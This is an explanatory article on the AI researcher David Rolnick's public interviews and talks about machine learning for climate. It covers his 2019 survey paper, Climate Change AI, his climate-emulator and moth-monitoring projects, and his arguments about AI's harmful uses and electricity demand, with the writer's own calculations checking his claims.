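# David Rolnick's public interviews and talks on AI, climate and research priorities

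## Who is David Rolnick, and where has he set out his views?

David Rolnick is a computer scientist in Montreal who applies machine learning to problems in climate and ecology. He is an assistant professor at McGill University and a core member of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. He also chairs Climate Change AI, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2019. Since then he has discussed AI and climate in podcasts, press interviews and lectures, covering what the technology can do, what harm it does, and how researchers should choose their problems.

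Machine learning, which makes up most of what people now call AI, is software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Generative AI is machine learning that produces text, images or other content, as ChatGPT does. A large language model (LLM) is a very large generative model trained mainly on text. Rolnick mostly talks about other kinds of software, such as programs that identify insects in photographs or speed up climate simulations. Lowey (2024) reported in *AI tools are spurring climate action but also present a danger* that his research group does not work with LLMs at all.

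The other two terms come from climate policy. Mitigation means reducing or preventing greenhouse gas emissions, such as by replacing a coal plant with wind turbines. Adaptation means preparing society for the effects of climate change, for instance by mapping which streets will flood.

### From mathematics to climate

Rolnick trained as a mathematician. He was an undergraduate at MIT and a Fulbright scholar at the Freie Universität Berlin, and completed a PhD in applied mathematics at MIT in 2018. His McGill University staff page, *David Rolnick*, lists Nir Shavit, Max Tegmark and Ed Boyden as his advisers. After his PhD, he was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, working with the neuroscientist Konrad Körding. One of his two research subjects is still deep learning theory, the mathematical study of neural networks (the layered systems of adjustable numerical connections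 behind most current machine learning). On the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Ep 16* (2019), he introduced himself first as a mathematician working on the foundations of the field, then mentioned climate.

He was still at Pennsylvania in April 2020 and had moved to McGill by mid-2021. At McGill he holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which includes research funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Mila's *David Rolnick* lists an adjunct professorship at the Université de Montréal, and Schmidt Sciences' *David Rolnick* records a 2024 early-career fellowship from its AI2050 programme. Lowey names IBM, Intel, Samsung, Microsoft and Google as funders of some of his work. Rolnick has criticised technology companies' contracts with oil producers, including those of Microsoft and Google.

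When CIFAR staff asked about his motives, Rolnick said he wanted to put his skills to use on "arguably the greatest problem that humanity faces" (Do and Rutka, 2023, *Accelerating climate solutions through AI*).

### The 2019 paper

The work that made Rolnick a public figure began in conversations with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and others at Mila about what machine learning could do for the climate. He knew people elsewhere were having similar discussions. He told the Future of Life Institute that he came to think these conversations could themselves have an effect if they gave people with strong technical skills something definite to work on.

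At NeurIPS, a major annual machine learning conference, he organised a lunch on the subject and asked researchers who already worked across the two fields to speak. One of them was Priya Donti, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who studied electricity grids. She recalled that much of the discussion was about what to do after the lunch. Rolnick approached her when he began to plan a paper.

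The result was *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), a survey in thirteen sections that run from electricity systems to finance. Its 22 authors include Bengio, the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng and Jennifer Chayes of Microsoft Research. Press accounts tend to lead with these names, but a footnote in the paper lists all four among the nine authors who "contributed expert advice". According to the same footnote, Rolnick conceived and edited the work, with Donti, Lynn Kaack and Kelly Kochanski, and twelve authors researched and wrote the individual sections. At least three of those twelve were doctoral students or postdocs at the time.

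Rolnick needed his co-authors because, by his own account, he knew far too little about the separate fields to judge which problems mattered in each. When asked why the paper dealt with machine learning, he said that it was a powerful tool and that he and his co-authors belonged to the machine learning community, but that other tools deserved the same kind of survey.

The paper addresses four groups of readers: researchers and engineers, entrepreneurs and investors, corporate leaders, and governments. To help them choose, the authors flagged some strategies as "high leverage", meaning that experts in the field had identified a bottleneck that machine learning seemed well suited to address. They also flagged strategies that would have their main effect after 2040 and those whose effect on emissions is uncertain. This made the paper unusually easy to use for people outside the field, which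 probably helps explain why podcast hosts and business journalists discussed it.

The paper's readership is harder to establish. Vollick (2023), in *David Rolnick, Mila*, reported more than 100,000 downloads of a version published in 2022, evidently the one in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Branswell (2025), in *AI for good*, called the paper one of the most widely read of 2019 in any field, but gave no figure. Vollick wrote for CIFAR, which funds Rolnick, and Branswell wrote for the magazine of Rolnick's university. In October 2019, Rolnick described "a hugely positive response", with people coming forward from academia, finance and elsewhere. He explained to Branswell that the paper "struck a nerve" among AI researchers who wanted to work on climate change but did not know how.

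The Future of Life Institute built its episode with Rolnick around the paper, and Thomas (2020) introduced him as its co-author in *Why Tech Plays a Crucial Role in Climate Change Research*.

### Climate Change AI

The paper came with a website, climatechange.ai, and Rolnick, Donti and Kaack founded an organisation of the same name around it in 2019. Kaack came from climate policy and was then a postdoctoral researcher in energy politics at ETH Zurich.

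It mainly connects people. In 2019 Rolnick called collaboration between fields the most important part of the work and in many ways the hardest. He has since described a second purpose, telling Branswell that the founders wanted to draw people into the new field while making sure it did not rest on hype or "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology alone can solve social problems.

The organisation runs webinars, tutorials and workshops at AI conferences, funds research, and advises companies and policymakers. Climate Change AI (2021) estimated that it had helped hundreds of researchers to find collaborators, learn skills or publish, though Donti said in the same announcement that "fundamental bottlenecks" still hindered the use of such research. The group remains active. Climate Change AI's *Summer School 2026 Resource Repository* (2026) holds lectures and tutorials from this year's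 online school, and the same site has pages for the COP31 climate conference and a workshop at NeurIPS 2026.

### The Innovators Under 35 award

In June 2021, MIT Technology Review put Rolnick on its annual list of 35 innovators under 35. The magazine's page, *David Rolnick*, lists him under "Energy & sustainability", while McGill Reporter's *David Rolnick named an MIT Technology Review 2021 Innovator Under 35* (2021) gives the category as "Pioneer". Both may be right, since the first is a field and the second is a kind of achievement.

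The magazine's reasons had more to do with his organising than with any single discovery. It credited him with leading the 2019 paper and with playing a leading part that year in organising the first climate workshops at three major AI conferences and an AI event at the United Nations climate conference. It also described his group's research, including work on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned from one set of examples to new situations, and meta-learning, a set of techniques that help a system learn from small or incomplete data. Rolnick considered both especially useful for biodiversity, where records are patchy. The profile also contains an early version of his view that harmful applications of machine learning, such as oil and gas exploration, are more worrying than its energy use.

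The magazine quoted Andrew Ng, whom it introduced as a co-founder of Google Brain and former chief scientist at Baidu. Ng called Rolnick "hugely influential in convening AI practitioners to work on climate change" and said that he had prompted a significant amount of activity. Ng was well placed to judge but not independent, because he was one of the 2019 paper's nine advising authors, which the profile does not mention.

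Donti made the list the same year. Rolnick saw their both being selected as support for the group's approach, which he described as an "impact-driven assessment of where AI is and isn't applicable".

### The interviews and talks, in order of date

One of Rolnick's podcast interviews has a full transcript, and one of his lectures has a full set of slides. For much of the rest, there are only quotations that a journalist selected, an abstract, or a few lines of show notes. The show notes confirm that a conversation took place but include almost nothing about what he said.

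The earliest item is Eye on AI's *Episode 24*, a 47-minute podcast with Rolnick and Donti released on 25 September 2019. Only the show notes are available in writing. In them, the host remarks that the response to the paper "was huge".

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released its episode on 22 October as part of a series on climate. This is the one with the transcript, and the best early source for his views in his own words. But he appeared with Donti, Kaack and Kochanski, who gave the long explanations of power grids, freight transport and cloud modelling. Rolnick spoke mainly about how the paper came about, satellite imagery, adaptation, finance and his general outlook.

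**2020.** Built In, a website about the technology industry, published Thomas's interview with Rolnick on 1 April as questions and answers. Rolnick's answers are short, and many respond to questions about investors, which may explain one of his more sweeping claims, that for venture capitalists there is no risk "when it comes to technology". He narrowed the claim in the same answer, saying that the technology is solid "in many of these cases". Five months earlier, he had told the Future of Life Institute that some climate technologies, such as nuclear fusion, were far from certain.

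Press interest grew in 2021 and 2022, around the time of the award. McGill University's page for journalists, *David Rolnick*, lists interviews with BNN Bloomberg (27 July 2021), the Jerusalem Post (3 July 2022) and CBC News (28 August 2022), but gives only their titles and dates.

On 19 January 2022, Rolnick spoke for 33 minutes with the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel on The Robot Brains Podcast. The written record of that episode, *David Rolnick on how machine learning can help tackle climate change* (2022), consists of show notes. Two undated podcast episodes also have only notes. The McGill AI Podcast's *David Rolnick* must be later than June 2021, because its notes mention the award. *Climate and AI with Dr. David Rolnick*, from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has a one-sentence description.

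There is a much fuller record of the lecture Rolnick gave online on 15 November 2022 for the digital humanism programme at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. TU Wien's *David Rolnick* (2022) provides an abstract, a video recording and the slides. In the slides, *Is AI good or bad for the climate?*, Rolnick sorted AI's effects on the climate into four groups: applications that help with mitigation or adaptation, applications that raise emissions, applications with uncertain or systemic effects, and the emissions from computing itself. No other document from these years sets out his position so systematically. Because the slides are terse, they are better evidence of his categories and figures than of how strongly he holds a view.

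In October 2023, CIFAR published two pieces about Rolnick, a short profile by Vollick on the 9th and a longer feature by Do and Rutka on the 24th. Both quote him directly, and CIFAR has an interest in presenting his work well. He also gave an invited talk that year at a NeurIPS workshop on computational sustainability. The conference page has a title, a slot for the video and an abstract for the talk, *AI-for-climate* (Rolnick, 2023). In the abstract, he argued that powerful machine learning tools often fall short on real problems.

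On 3 January 2024, the Canadian science-policy publication Research Money published Lowey's article based on an interview with Rolnick, which quotes him extensively. Rolnick is blunter here than anywhere before, especially about the attention generative AI receives. Lowey mixes the quotations with paraphrase and his own material, such as a market forecast for AI in the oil industry, so only the words in quotation marks can safely be attributed to Rolnick.

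Branswell's feature in McGill News appeared in September 2025. It quotes Rolnick and covers his laboratory and one of his doctoral students.

On 13 January 2026, Rolnick gave the opening keynote, "AI and Climate Change: Opportunities, Challenges, and Dangers", at a two-day workshop of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The workshop's slide deck, *Accelerating Climate Progress with AI*, shows a half-hour slot and a title slide for him, but not the slides from his talk. Kaack was on the planning committee, and Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the sponsors of the roundtable that hosted the workshop.

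## What does he say AI can do for the climate, and why not more?

In his public talks, Rolnick sorts AI's climate uses by the kind of work the software does. In the Vienna lecture of November 2022, he named five kinds: gathering information, running equipment more efficiently, forecasting, speeding up simulations and helping scientists discover materials.

### Five kinds of work

Satellites take far more pictures of forests than people can inspect. A program trained on labelled images can scan them all and map where trees have disappeared. Rolnick told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that deforestation is illegal in many places but hard to police, and such maps would show the authorities where to look. Other programs scan large collections of text, and in a 2022 interview with Mila he gave the example of searching companies' financial reports for climate-related disclosures.

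The efficiency gains come from better control. In an office building, software can predict when people will arrive and heat or cool the rooms only when needed. Rolnick's group has worked on this kind of system with the Montreal company BrainBox AI. Power grids are harder to control because calculating exactly how much each generator should produce takes too long. Operators simplify the problem instead, which wastes power. A neural network can estimate an answer quickly, but a bad estimate may exceed the grid's physical limits and risk a blackout. Rolnick, Donti and their colleague Zico Kolter built those limits into the network. In Vienna, Rolnick reported that it solved the problem 10 to 100 times faster than traditional methods while staying within the limits.

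Grid operators need forecasts because electricity supply must equal demand at every moment. Wind and sunshine vary, so operators keep coal and gas plants running on standby, which emits carbon dioxide. Rolnick and colleagues explained in the 2019 paper that better short-term forecasts let operators rely on fewer of these plants. Rolnick said the importance of forecasting had surprised him, since too much solar power can cause problems as well as too little.

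Researchers speed up simulations by building emulators, which are machine learning models trained to approximate slow physical calculations faster but less accurately. In materials research, a model learns from past experiments and suggests which candidates to test next for uses such as batteries, solar cells or industrial catalysts. Chemists still do the laboratory work, but they may need fewer attempts. Speaking to Mila, Rolnick cited materials research as an example of a use that may take longer to arrive.

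Rolnick's latest list leaves out materials discovery and keeps the other four. It appears in *AI and Climate Change*, evidently the slides from his January 2026 keynote. The omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, especially since *Taking AI to the front lines of climate action*, an undated profile from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, includes catalysts for making fuels such as hydrogen among his group's projects.

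### The Canadian climate emulator

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, water and energy move through it. One of the slowest parts is radiative transfer, the calculation of how sunlight and the Earth's own heat travel up and down through the air. Every layer affects the others. For example, a high, reflective cloud changes how much sunlight the water vapour near the ground absorbs. To save time, modellers run this calculation only every few steps and estimate the values in between, which introduces errors.

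Rolnick co-authored *ClimART* (Rühling Cachay, Ramesh and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for training neural networks to do the job instead. His co-authors included two scientists at Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal environment department. The team took a snapshot of the Canadian climate model's simulated atmosphere every 205 hours from 1979 to 2014. Each snapshot contains 8,192 vertical columns of air, each with 49 layers. The model's physics code then computed the right answer for every column, giving more than 10 million worked examples.

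A network receives the temperature, pressure, water vapour and greenhouse gases in a column of air, the angle of the sun and the reflectivity of the ground. It learns to predict the radiation flowing up and down at each boundary between layers. The heating of a layer is calculated by subtracting the net upward flow at its top from the net upward flow at its bottom, dividing by the pressure difference between the two, and multiplying by a constant. Because the network learns to imitate the physics code, it also reproduces that code's mistakes. Rolnick calls this approach "a way to cut a corner in the simulation" (Do and Rutka).

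The table gives the time for one global snapshot and the typical error in watts per square metre. A GPU (graphics processor) is a chip that does many calculations at once.

| Method | Seconds without a GPU | Seconds with a GPU | Error, 2007–14 | Error, 2097–99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics code | 2.0–3.4 | cannot use one | – | – |
| Simple network | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.70 | over 100 |
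| Graph network | 28 | 0.17 | 0.65 | about 30 |
| Convolutional network | 3.2 | 0.022 | 0.30 | under 18 |

With a GPU, the convolutional network, the most accurate of the three, is roughly 90 to 155 times as fast as the physics code, but without one it is hardly any faster. This could matter in practice, because Lowey reported in January 2024 that the department had no access to supercomputers with GPUs. The comparison also favours the networks because the team timed the physics code processing the columns one after another, whereas in a real climate run it processes them in parallel. But nobody had yet tuned the networks for speed.

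The last column is the most worrying for climate work. The team trained its networks on three years, 1990, 1999 and 2003, and greenhouse gas concentrations at the end of this century lie far outside that range. Rühling Cachay and colleagues warned that even a minor bias, acceptable in a short weather forecast, could spoil a long climate projection. Training on simulated future years might fix much of this problem, but the team held those years back to test the networks on unfamiliar conditions. The tests also covered only sunlight passing through air without clouds or airborne particles.

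Rolnick told Lowey that the method brings "a slight loss in accuracy but a great improvement in speed". The 2021 results support this for today's climate under a clear sky but not for a much warmer climate, although later versions may do better. In October 2023 he said the department was building his group's tools into its national climate models, and three months later Lowey reported the same. Neither article gives the speed or error of the version being built in.

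Emulation now covers far more than single routines. *CAMulator* (2025) emulates an entire atmosphere model and simulates 480 years a day on one GPU, while the original simulates 14 years a day on ten supercomputer nodes. The advertised 350-fold speed-up appears to compare the GPU with a single node; compared with all ten, it is about 34-fold. The Canadian department now has an AI emulator for global weather too, and published data from it in June 2025 under the name *Global Environmental eMuLator*.

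### The moth cameras

Rolnick's other long-running project counts insects. A solar-powered ultraviolet lamp draws moths to a pale screen at night, and a camera photographs them. Moths suit the method because they make up about a fifth of insect species, come readily to light, and often differ enough in appearance to be identified from a photograph.

Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring*, described the software, which works in four stages:

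1. A detector finds every insect in the picture. To train it without drawing thousands of outlines by hand, the team cut 2,600 insects out of 300 trap photographs and pasted them at random onto empty backgrounds.
2. A classifier separates moths from everything else. It was right for 95% of 1,000 insects that experts had labelled.
3. A second classifier names the species from a regional list, which typically runs to several thousand.
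4. A tracker compares successive photographs by position, size and appearance, so as not to count the same moth twice. The team had no labelled data to score this stage and judged it by eye.

Identifying the species is the hardest stage. Too few experts are available to label trap photographs in bulk, so the classifier learns mostly from pictures that the public has uploaded to the website iNaturalist. These look different from the trap images, which are small, blurry crops of moths on a screen. For a list of species from Quebec and Vermont, the classifier correctly identified 86% of the reference photographs but only 78% of a small set of trap photographs. An error rate of about one in five may be acceptable for tracking common species over time, but it is too high for reporting a rare species on the classifier's result alone.

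The reported number of discoveries has grown quickly. In October 2023 Vollick credited the project, by then running in six countries, with more than 100 new species, and Lowey gave the same figure in January 2024. In September 2025 Rolnick told Branswell about a trip to the high-altitude rainforest of Panama, where computer scientists and entomologists had found about 2,000 species, of which 1,000 were "probably new to science". Taxonomists must still examine and describe each one, but the proportion is plausible. A graduate student who joined an expedition to another Panamanian site recalled in *Barro Colorado Island* that over 25% of the species photographed in one week were new.

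The software works least well in places with so many unknown species. The Montreal Insectarium, a partner in the project, found that the AI identified insects poorly in Panama because its reference database was too small, according to Espace pour la vie's *Nocturnal insects under Insectarium's watchful eye*. An ordinary classifier always picks a name from its list, even for a species that is not on it. Training it to return "none of these" is difficult because, as *CUBE* (2026) explains, an unknown insect may have the same wing shape, texture and colours as a known one. In his recent slides, Rolnick presents undescribed species as the open research problem. His group is building software to flag possible new species, but he told Branswell that specialists still have to identify the rare ones and interpret the data.

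The emulator and the cameras give people better information for adaptation and conservation, but somebody still has to act on it, and neither tool reduces emissions directly.

### Why he rejects the silver bullet

Rolnick told Lowey to look for many "medium-sized impacts" from AI rather than one big one, because the opportunities are spread across energy, heavy industry, transport, farming and forestry. In steel and cement, he said, even slight improvements in efficiency would matter because the emissions are so large. He has never put a number on "medium-sized", which makes the claim hard to test. Some important problems hardly involve AI. His example in 2019 was hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Cutting them would have a huge effect, but he saw no clear role for machine learning.

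He also thinks AI mostly helps people with problems they already recognised. "It can speed up but not change the kind of work that you do," he told Lowey. This is the most doubtful step in his argument, because a large enough gain in speed can change the work. A climate scientist who can simulate thousands of years in a few days can study rare extremes that previously took too long to simulate. A camera that runs every night can survey forests that no entomologist has time to visit.

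Getting tools into use is another obstacle. Rolnick told Mila that steel and cement makers adopt new technology slowly, partly because they need strong guarantees that it is reliable. Experts outside AI know which problems are worth solving, and the users often know nothing about AI. For the moth project, that meant building software that an ecologist can run without help. He thinks access to tools achieves little if an organisation lacks the people to work with them.

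Even when an AI tool works well, society still has to make the political decisions. The 2019 paper said of technology in general that society had had suitable technologies for years and had largely not adopted them. Asked that autumn how hopeful he was, Rolnick answered "I'm terrified", because technology can make decisions easier but can't make them for society. He added that climate change is not an on-off switch and that every reduction in emissions limits the damage.

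Finally, he warns that attractive tools can be a harmful distraction. He told Mila that techno-solutionism can divert "attention or funding from other strategies for climate action", and he warned in Vienna that it can contribute to greenwashing. The danger is plausible, but he has offered no estimate of how much money or attention AI has diverted.

Rolnick's core view has stayed the same. He called AI "not a silver bullet" in 2019 and 2022, and again on a Montreal conference panel, where he said it was "not the most important" tool but "a powerful one" (ITBusiness.ca's *Experts talk measuring the impact of AI on climate change*). In 2020 he told Thomas that the truth lay between AI solving everything and AI being all hype.

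His emphasis and tone have changed. In 2019 he was mainly recruiting, and the paper promised corporate leaders "massive efficiency gains" if they adopted machine learning at scale. By 2022 he was warning about techno-solutionism and about a few institutions controlling the data. In January 2024, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT, he used the words "snake oil". In 2025 he was milder, saying that people jump at "flashy tools" without thinking hard about what will be useful to them.

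### Testing the argument

Rolnick said the idea of AI "radically reshaping an industry is generally snake oil", spread by people who do not understand what AI can do. Software development is now a clear counter-example. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. One transformed industry does not refute Rolnick, since he said "generally" and had just allowed that AI "can truly be a game-changer" in some situations. But the people who predicted the change in software understood AI's prospects there better than he allowed.

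Programming suits AI unusually well. A computer can often check within seconds whether code works, a failed attempt wastes little time or money, and anyone can copy a good result immediately. But a cement maker has to experiment on expensive equipment that must keep running, and much of the carbon dioxide comes from the limestone itself, so a more efficient kiln wouldn't prevent it. A farmer may wait a whole season for one result. Donti pointed out in 2019 that the software habit of moving fast and breaking things could cause blackouts on power grids.

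AI's success in software will probably carry over to energy, cement and farming first in calculation and design work, such as planning a grid or searching for a new kind of cement. Building the power lines and refitting the plants will take longer. Rolnick's caution about these industries still looks reasonable, though in his own statements he gives no measured emissions savings from AI in any of them.

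Andrew Beebe argues that AI can bring larger gains in *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (Heatmap News, 2026). He concedes that data centres cause heavy carbon emissions, then turns to contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that aircraft leave behind, and a 17-week Google trial on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. If software can predict where contrails will form, airlines can avoid those areas without buying new aircraft. Heatmap presents Beebe as an investor, and its keywords for the article include the venture capital firm Obvious Ventures and the AI start-ups CuspAI and Periodic Labs. Investors in such companies stand to gain if readers accept the argument, which is a reason to check the evidence but does not make the argument wrong.

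The best argument for large gains is that AI could lower costs. If AI helps find a much cheaper battery or a cleaner cement, companies will buy it to save money, and less will depend on governments.

Dotson (2026) replies in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, written for the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that the main obstacle is a lack of political will and that waiting will make warming worse. Long-term warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted, so Dotson compared two paths for US emissions. In one, the country starts cutting at once and reaches zero in 2050. In the other, it waits for a breakthrough and then cuts very fast. The second path produces more than four times as much carbon dioxide.

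Dotson calls the scenarios stylised, and the ratio depends heavily on the length of the wait. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 25 years, they total 12.5 years' worth of today's emissions. Waiting ten years at today's level before starting the same decline gives 22.5 years' worth, or 1.8 times as much. On these assumptions, the country would have to wait almost four decades for the total to be four times as large. Even the ten-year delay is harmful, and no later invention prevents the warming from carbon already emitted.

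The calculation is an argument against waiting for AI, which Rolnick has never proposed, but not against using AI while cutting emissions now. Dotson accepts that AI can improve forecasts and may speed up engineering. Dotson also says that renewable energy has become one of the fastest-growing sources of power because solar panels and wind turbines have become cheaper. Better technology was partly responsible for that growth, so political will cannot be the only thing that matters, and a tool that made clean technology cheaper could achieve more than "medium-sized" suggests.

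## How does he say AI makes climate change worse?

In his Vienna lecture, Rolnick sorted AI's effects into four groups, using a scheme that he, Kaack, Donti and others published in Nature Climate Change in 2022. One group is helpful uses. Another is harmful uses, where AI directly serves an activity with high emissions, and his examples were oil and gas extraction and fast fashion. He placed advertising and self-driving cars in a third group, systemic effects, which come from AI changing how people buy and travel and may raise or lower emissions. The last group is computing itself, which covers the electricity that AI uses and the manufacture of its hardware.

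The same software can help or harm the climate, depending on its owner's goals. Companies often use AI to cut costs, and Rolnick pointed out that the cheapest option doesn't always have the lowest emissions. If a delivery company spends more on drivers' wages than on fuel, its route planner may pick a fast motorway over a slower route that uses less fuel.

### Oil and gas

To look for oil, a survey crew sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes from the rock layers. Geologists can spend months tracing those layers by eye to find places where oil or gas may have collected. A neural network trained on surveys that geologists have marked can trace the layers in a new survey much faster. During drilling, software compares readings from the drill with records from earlier wells and suggests how to steer the drill. Once a field is producing, other models predict how underground pressure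 and flow will change, which helps engineers decide where to inject water and how hard to run each pump.

These AI tools lower the cost of finding and producing each barrel. They also help companies reach oil and gas in shale, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Leveraging AI for decarbonization in the energy sector*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that AI could raise technically recoverable oil and gas reserves by 5% and make a deepwater project 10% cheaper, the Guardian reported in *‘Just an unbelievable amount of pollution’*.

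Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed a petroleum engineer for their risk assessment, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The engineer recalled that India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation had drilled at three sites chosen with AI. All three wells were productive. Three wells are too few to show how often such software is right, and the interviewers treat their conversations as illustrations.

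Lowey reported in January 2024 that Rolnick pointed to contracts under which Amazon, Microsoft and Google help oil companies speed up exploration and extraction, including in Alberta's oil sands. Greenpeace described 14 such contracts in 2020, according to Electrek, and Rolnick recommended the report to his Vienna audience.

But Google had changed its position by the time Rolnick spoke to Lowey. O'Brien (2020), in *Google says it won't build AI tools for oil and gas drillers*, reported that the company would no longer build custom AI for oil and gas extraction, which set it apart from Microsoft and Amazon. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that Google would not confirm whether this promise also covered businesses that transport, refine and sell oil. The wording also left Google free to sell drillers ordinary cloud computing.

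Microsoft has faced the most pressure since then. Holly Alpine, a senior manager there, and her husband Will, also a manager, quit in 2024 and started a campaign, according to Changemakr Asia's *Dangerous consequences*. A climate policy expert told Schön and colleagues that Microsoft has relatively many oil and gas contracts, and that it renamed its "AI in Oil & Gas" web page "AI in Energy" after public criticism. The expert added that outsiders struggle to learn what oil companies do with the technology, because they have little information beyond promotional videos and a few interviews.

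In Vienna, Rolnick cited an estimate that AI and advanced analytics would bring fossil fuel companies more than $400 billion in additional profit by 2025. That is weak evidence of climate harm because it was a forecast, and a company can earn more by cutting costs without selling more oil. Claims about how much more oil AI helps companies produce are more useful.

### One contract in tonnes of carbon dioxide

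In February 2019, ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's technology could help it produce up to 50,000 more oil-equivalent barrels a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Oil-equivalent barrels count oil and gas together by energy content. Microsoft (2019) published the same announcement.

Over a year, 50,000 barrels a day comes to 18.25 million barrels. Burning a barrel of crude oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the extra output would release about 7.8 million tonnes a year if it were all oil. Gas with the same energy content releases about 0.31 tonnes, so the total would be about 5.7 million tonnes if it were all gas.

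The 50,000 barrels were the forecast maximum, and the companies credited a package that included machine learning, cloud computing, business software and connected sensors. ExxonMobil already planned to raise its Permian output from 300,000 to 600,000 barrels a day by 2025, so the package would account for at most a sixth of the growth. AOG Digital's *Exxon, Microsoft Ink Cloud Computing Deal for U.S. Shale* reports that the package would also detect equipment leaks sooner. That could prevent some methane emissions.

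The net effect on the climate is smaller than 7.8 million tonnes because some of the new oil replaces oil that another company would have sold. The extra supply lowers the price slightly, so consumers burn a little more and other producers pump a little less. If each 1% fall in price leads consumers to buy *d*% more and other producers to supply *s*% less, the share of the new oil that adds to world consumption is *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*). With illustrative values of 0.2 for *d* and 0.6 for *s*, the share is a quarter and the net increase is about 2 million tonnes. If both sides respond equally, the increase is 3.9 million tonnes. It could be close to zero if the big exporting countries cut production to keep the price steady.

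A one-year calculation also leaves out a slower effect. The policy expert argued that AI keeps oil companies competitive for longer and that lower prices delay the switch to alternatives.

### Advertising, cars and disinformation

Rolnick told Lowey that automated advertising is "an unmeasured but extremely significant contributor" to the world's use of resources and energy. If nobody has measured the effect, he can't know that it is extremely significant. He was more careful in Vienna, where he wrote that advertising systems "may be greatly increasing" emissions. An advert may persuade somebody to buy a second pair of shoes, or only to buy the same pair from a different shop. Emissions rise much more in the first case, and one advertiser's sales figures can't distinguish the two cases.

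Rolnick also argues that self-driving cars could raise emissions by leading people to drive more. A person who can work or sleep on the way may accept a longer commute, or take the car instead of the train. This is a rebound effect, in which people use something more because it has become cheaper or easier. If self-driving software cut the fuel burned per kilometre by 10%, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the saving. The extra kilometres would cause few emissions if the car were electric and charged from a clean grid.

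Self-driving buses could have the opposite effect by making public transport cheaper to run. Rolnick said the same technology could have positive effects if society prioritized buses. He told Lowey that "the impacts of technology are not inevitable." He also warned in Vienna about lock-in, where a technology becomes so entrenched that alternatives struggle to compete. A city that rebuilds its streets around private self-driving cars will find it harder to make room for trams later.

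Rolnick also worries about climate disinformation. He said in 2024 that large language models were designed to create "text that looks true", which makes falsehoods much easier to produce than accurate work. Developers have since made the models more accurate, but a propagandist can still ask for a misleading article. Schön and colleagues describe how emissions could rise as a result: false claims weaken public support for climate policy, governments then regulate less, and the people spreading the claims benefit. These steps are plausible, but nobody can yet estimate the resulting emissions in tonnes.

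### How much electricity does AI use?

In 2021 Rolnick told MIT Technology Review that he was "much more worried about negative applications of machine learning" than about its energy use. This was a reasonable view then. Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services, used only 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010 while doing about 5.5 times as much computing, according to Donti's 2024 slides, *Why your work matters for climate in more ways than you think*. More efficient machines had offset nearly all the extra electricity that the added computing would have needed.

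A year later, in Vienna, Rolnick put the whole information technology sector at 1% to 4% of global emissions and noted that AI made up 15% of Google's server energy use. If AI had accounted for the same share of the whole sector's emissions, it would have caused 0.15% to 0.6% of global emissions. He judged AI's own emissions "likely significantly smaller" than the harm from its uses. He added that technology companies may have an incentive to talk about efficient computing instead of re-examining what their algorithms do.

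In his January 2026 talk, Rolnick gave energy much more attention than before. On one slide, he charted AI's estimated energy consumption beside the total electricity use of the world, the United States and low-income countries in 2023. On the next, he described large generative models with the words "massive energy". Neither oil nor advertising appears on the slides, but he may have discussed them aloud, since he had said the talk would cover "dangers" as well as opportunities.

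Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The table shows both numbers alongside Rolnick's three comparison figures.

| Compared with electricity use in 2023 by | TWh | Data centres, 2025 | Data centres, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
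| The world | 29,479 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| The United States | 4,249 | 11% | 22% |
| Low-income countries | 126 | 3.8 times | 7.5 times |

A reader who sees only one row may conclude that data centres hardly matter (top) or that they are a leading cause of climate change (bottom). The share of the world total is the better guide to their effect on the climate, because carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. The comparison with low-income countries mostly shows how little electricity their people have, which makes it a good argument about fairness but a poor measure of warming.

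The figures also cover all data centres, including those that store files and stream films. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, cites an IEA estimate that AI accounts for roughly 15% of data centres' electricity demand. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres' total use in 2024 at 415 TWh, so AI's share would be about 62 TWh. Consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If all of AI's electricity use grew at that rate, it reached about 93 TWh, which is 0.3% of the world's electricity and three-quarters of what low-income countries use.

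Rapid growth is the main reason to worry more now than in 2021. Electricity use by all data centres rose by 17% in 2025, nearly three times the increase between 2010 and 2018. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people now give AI much harder tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

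Emissions also depend on the source of the power. Developers in the United States who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of these plants to supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. It still projects that data centres will cause only about 2% of the power sector's emissions in 2035, or 350 million tonnes. Joshi cites a much higher forecast from Bloomberg New Energy Finance, which expects data centres to raise the sector's emissions by 10% over the coming decade.

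### Does his 2021 ranking still hold?

It probably does, but with much less certainty. Computing has grown quickly, and the harm from AI's uses remains almost unmeasured.

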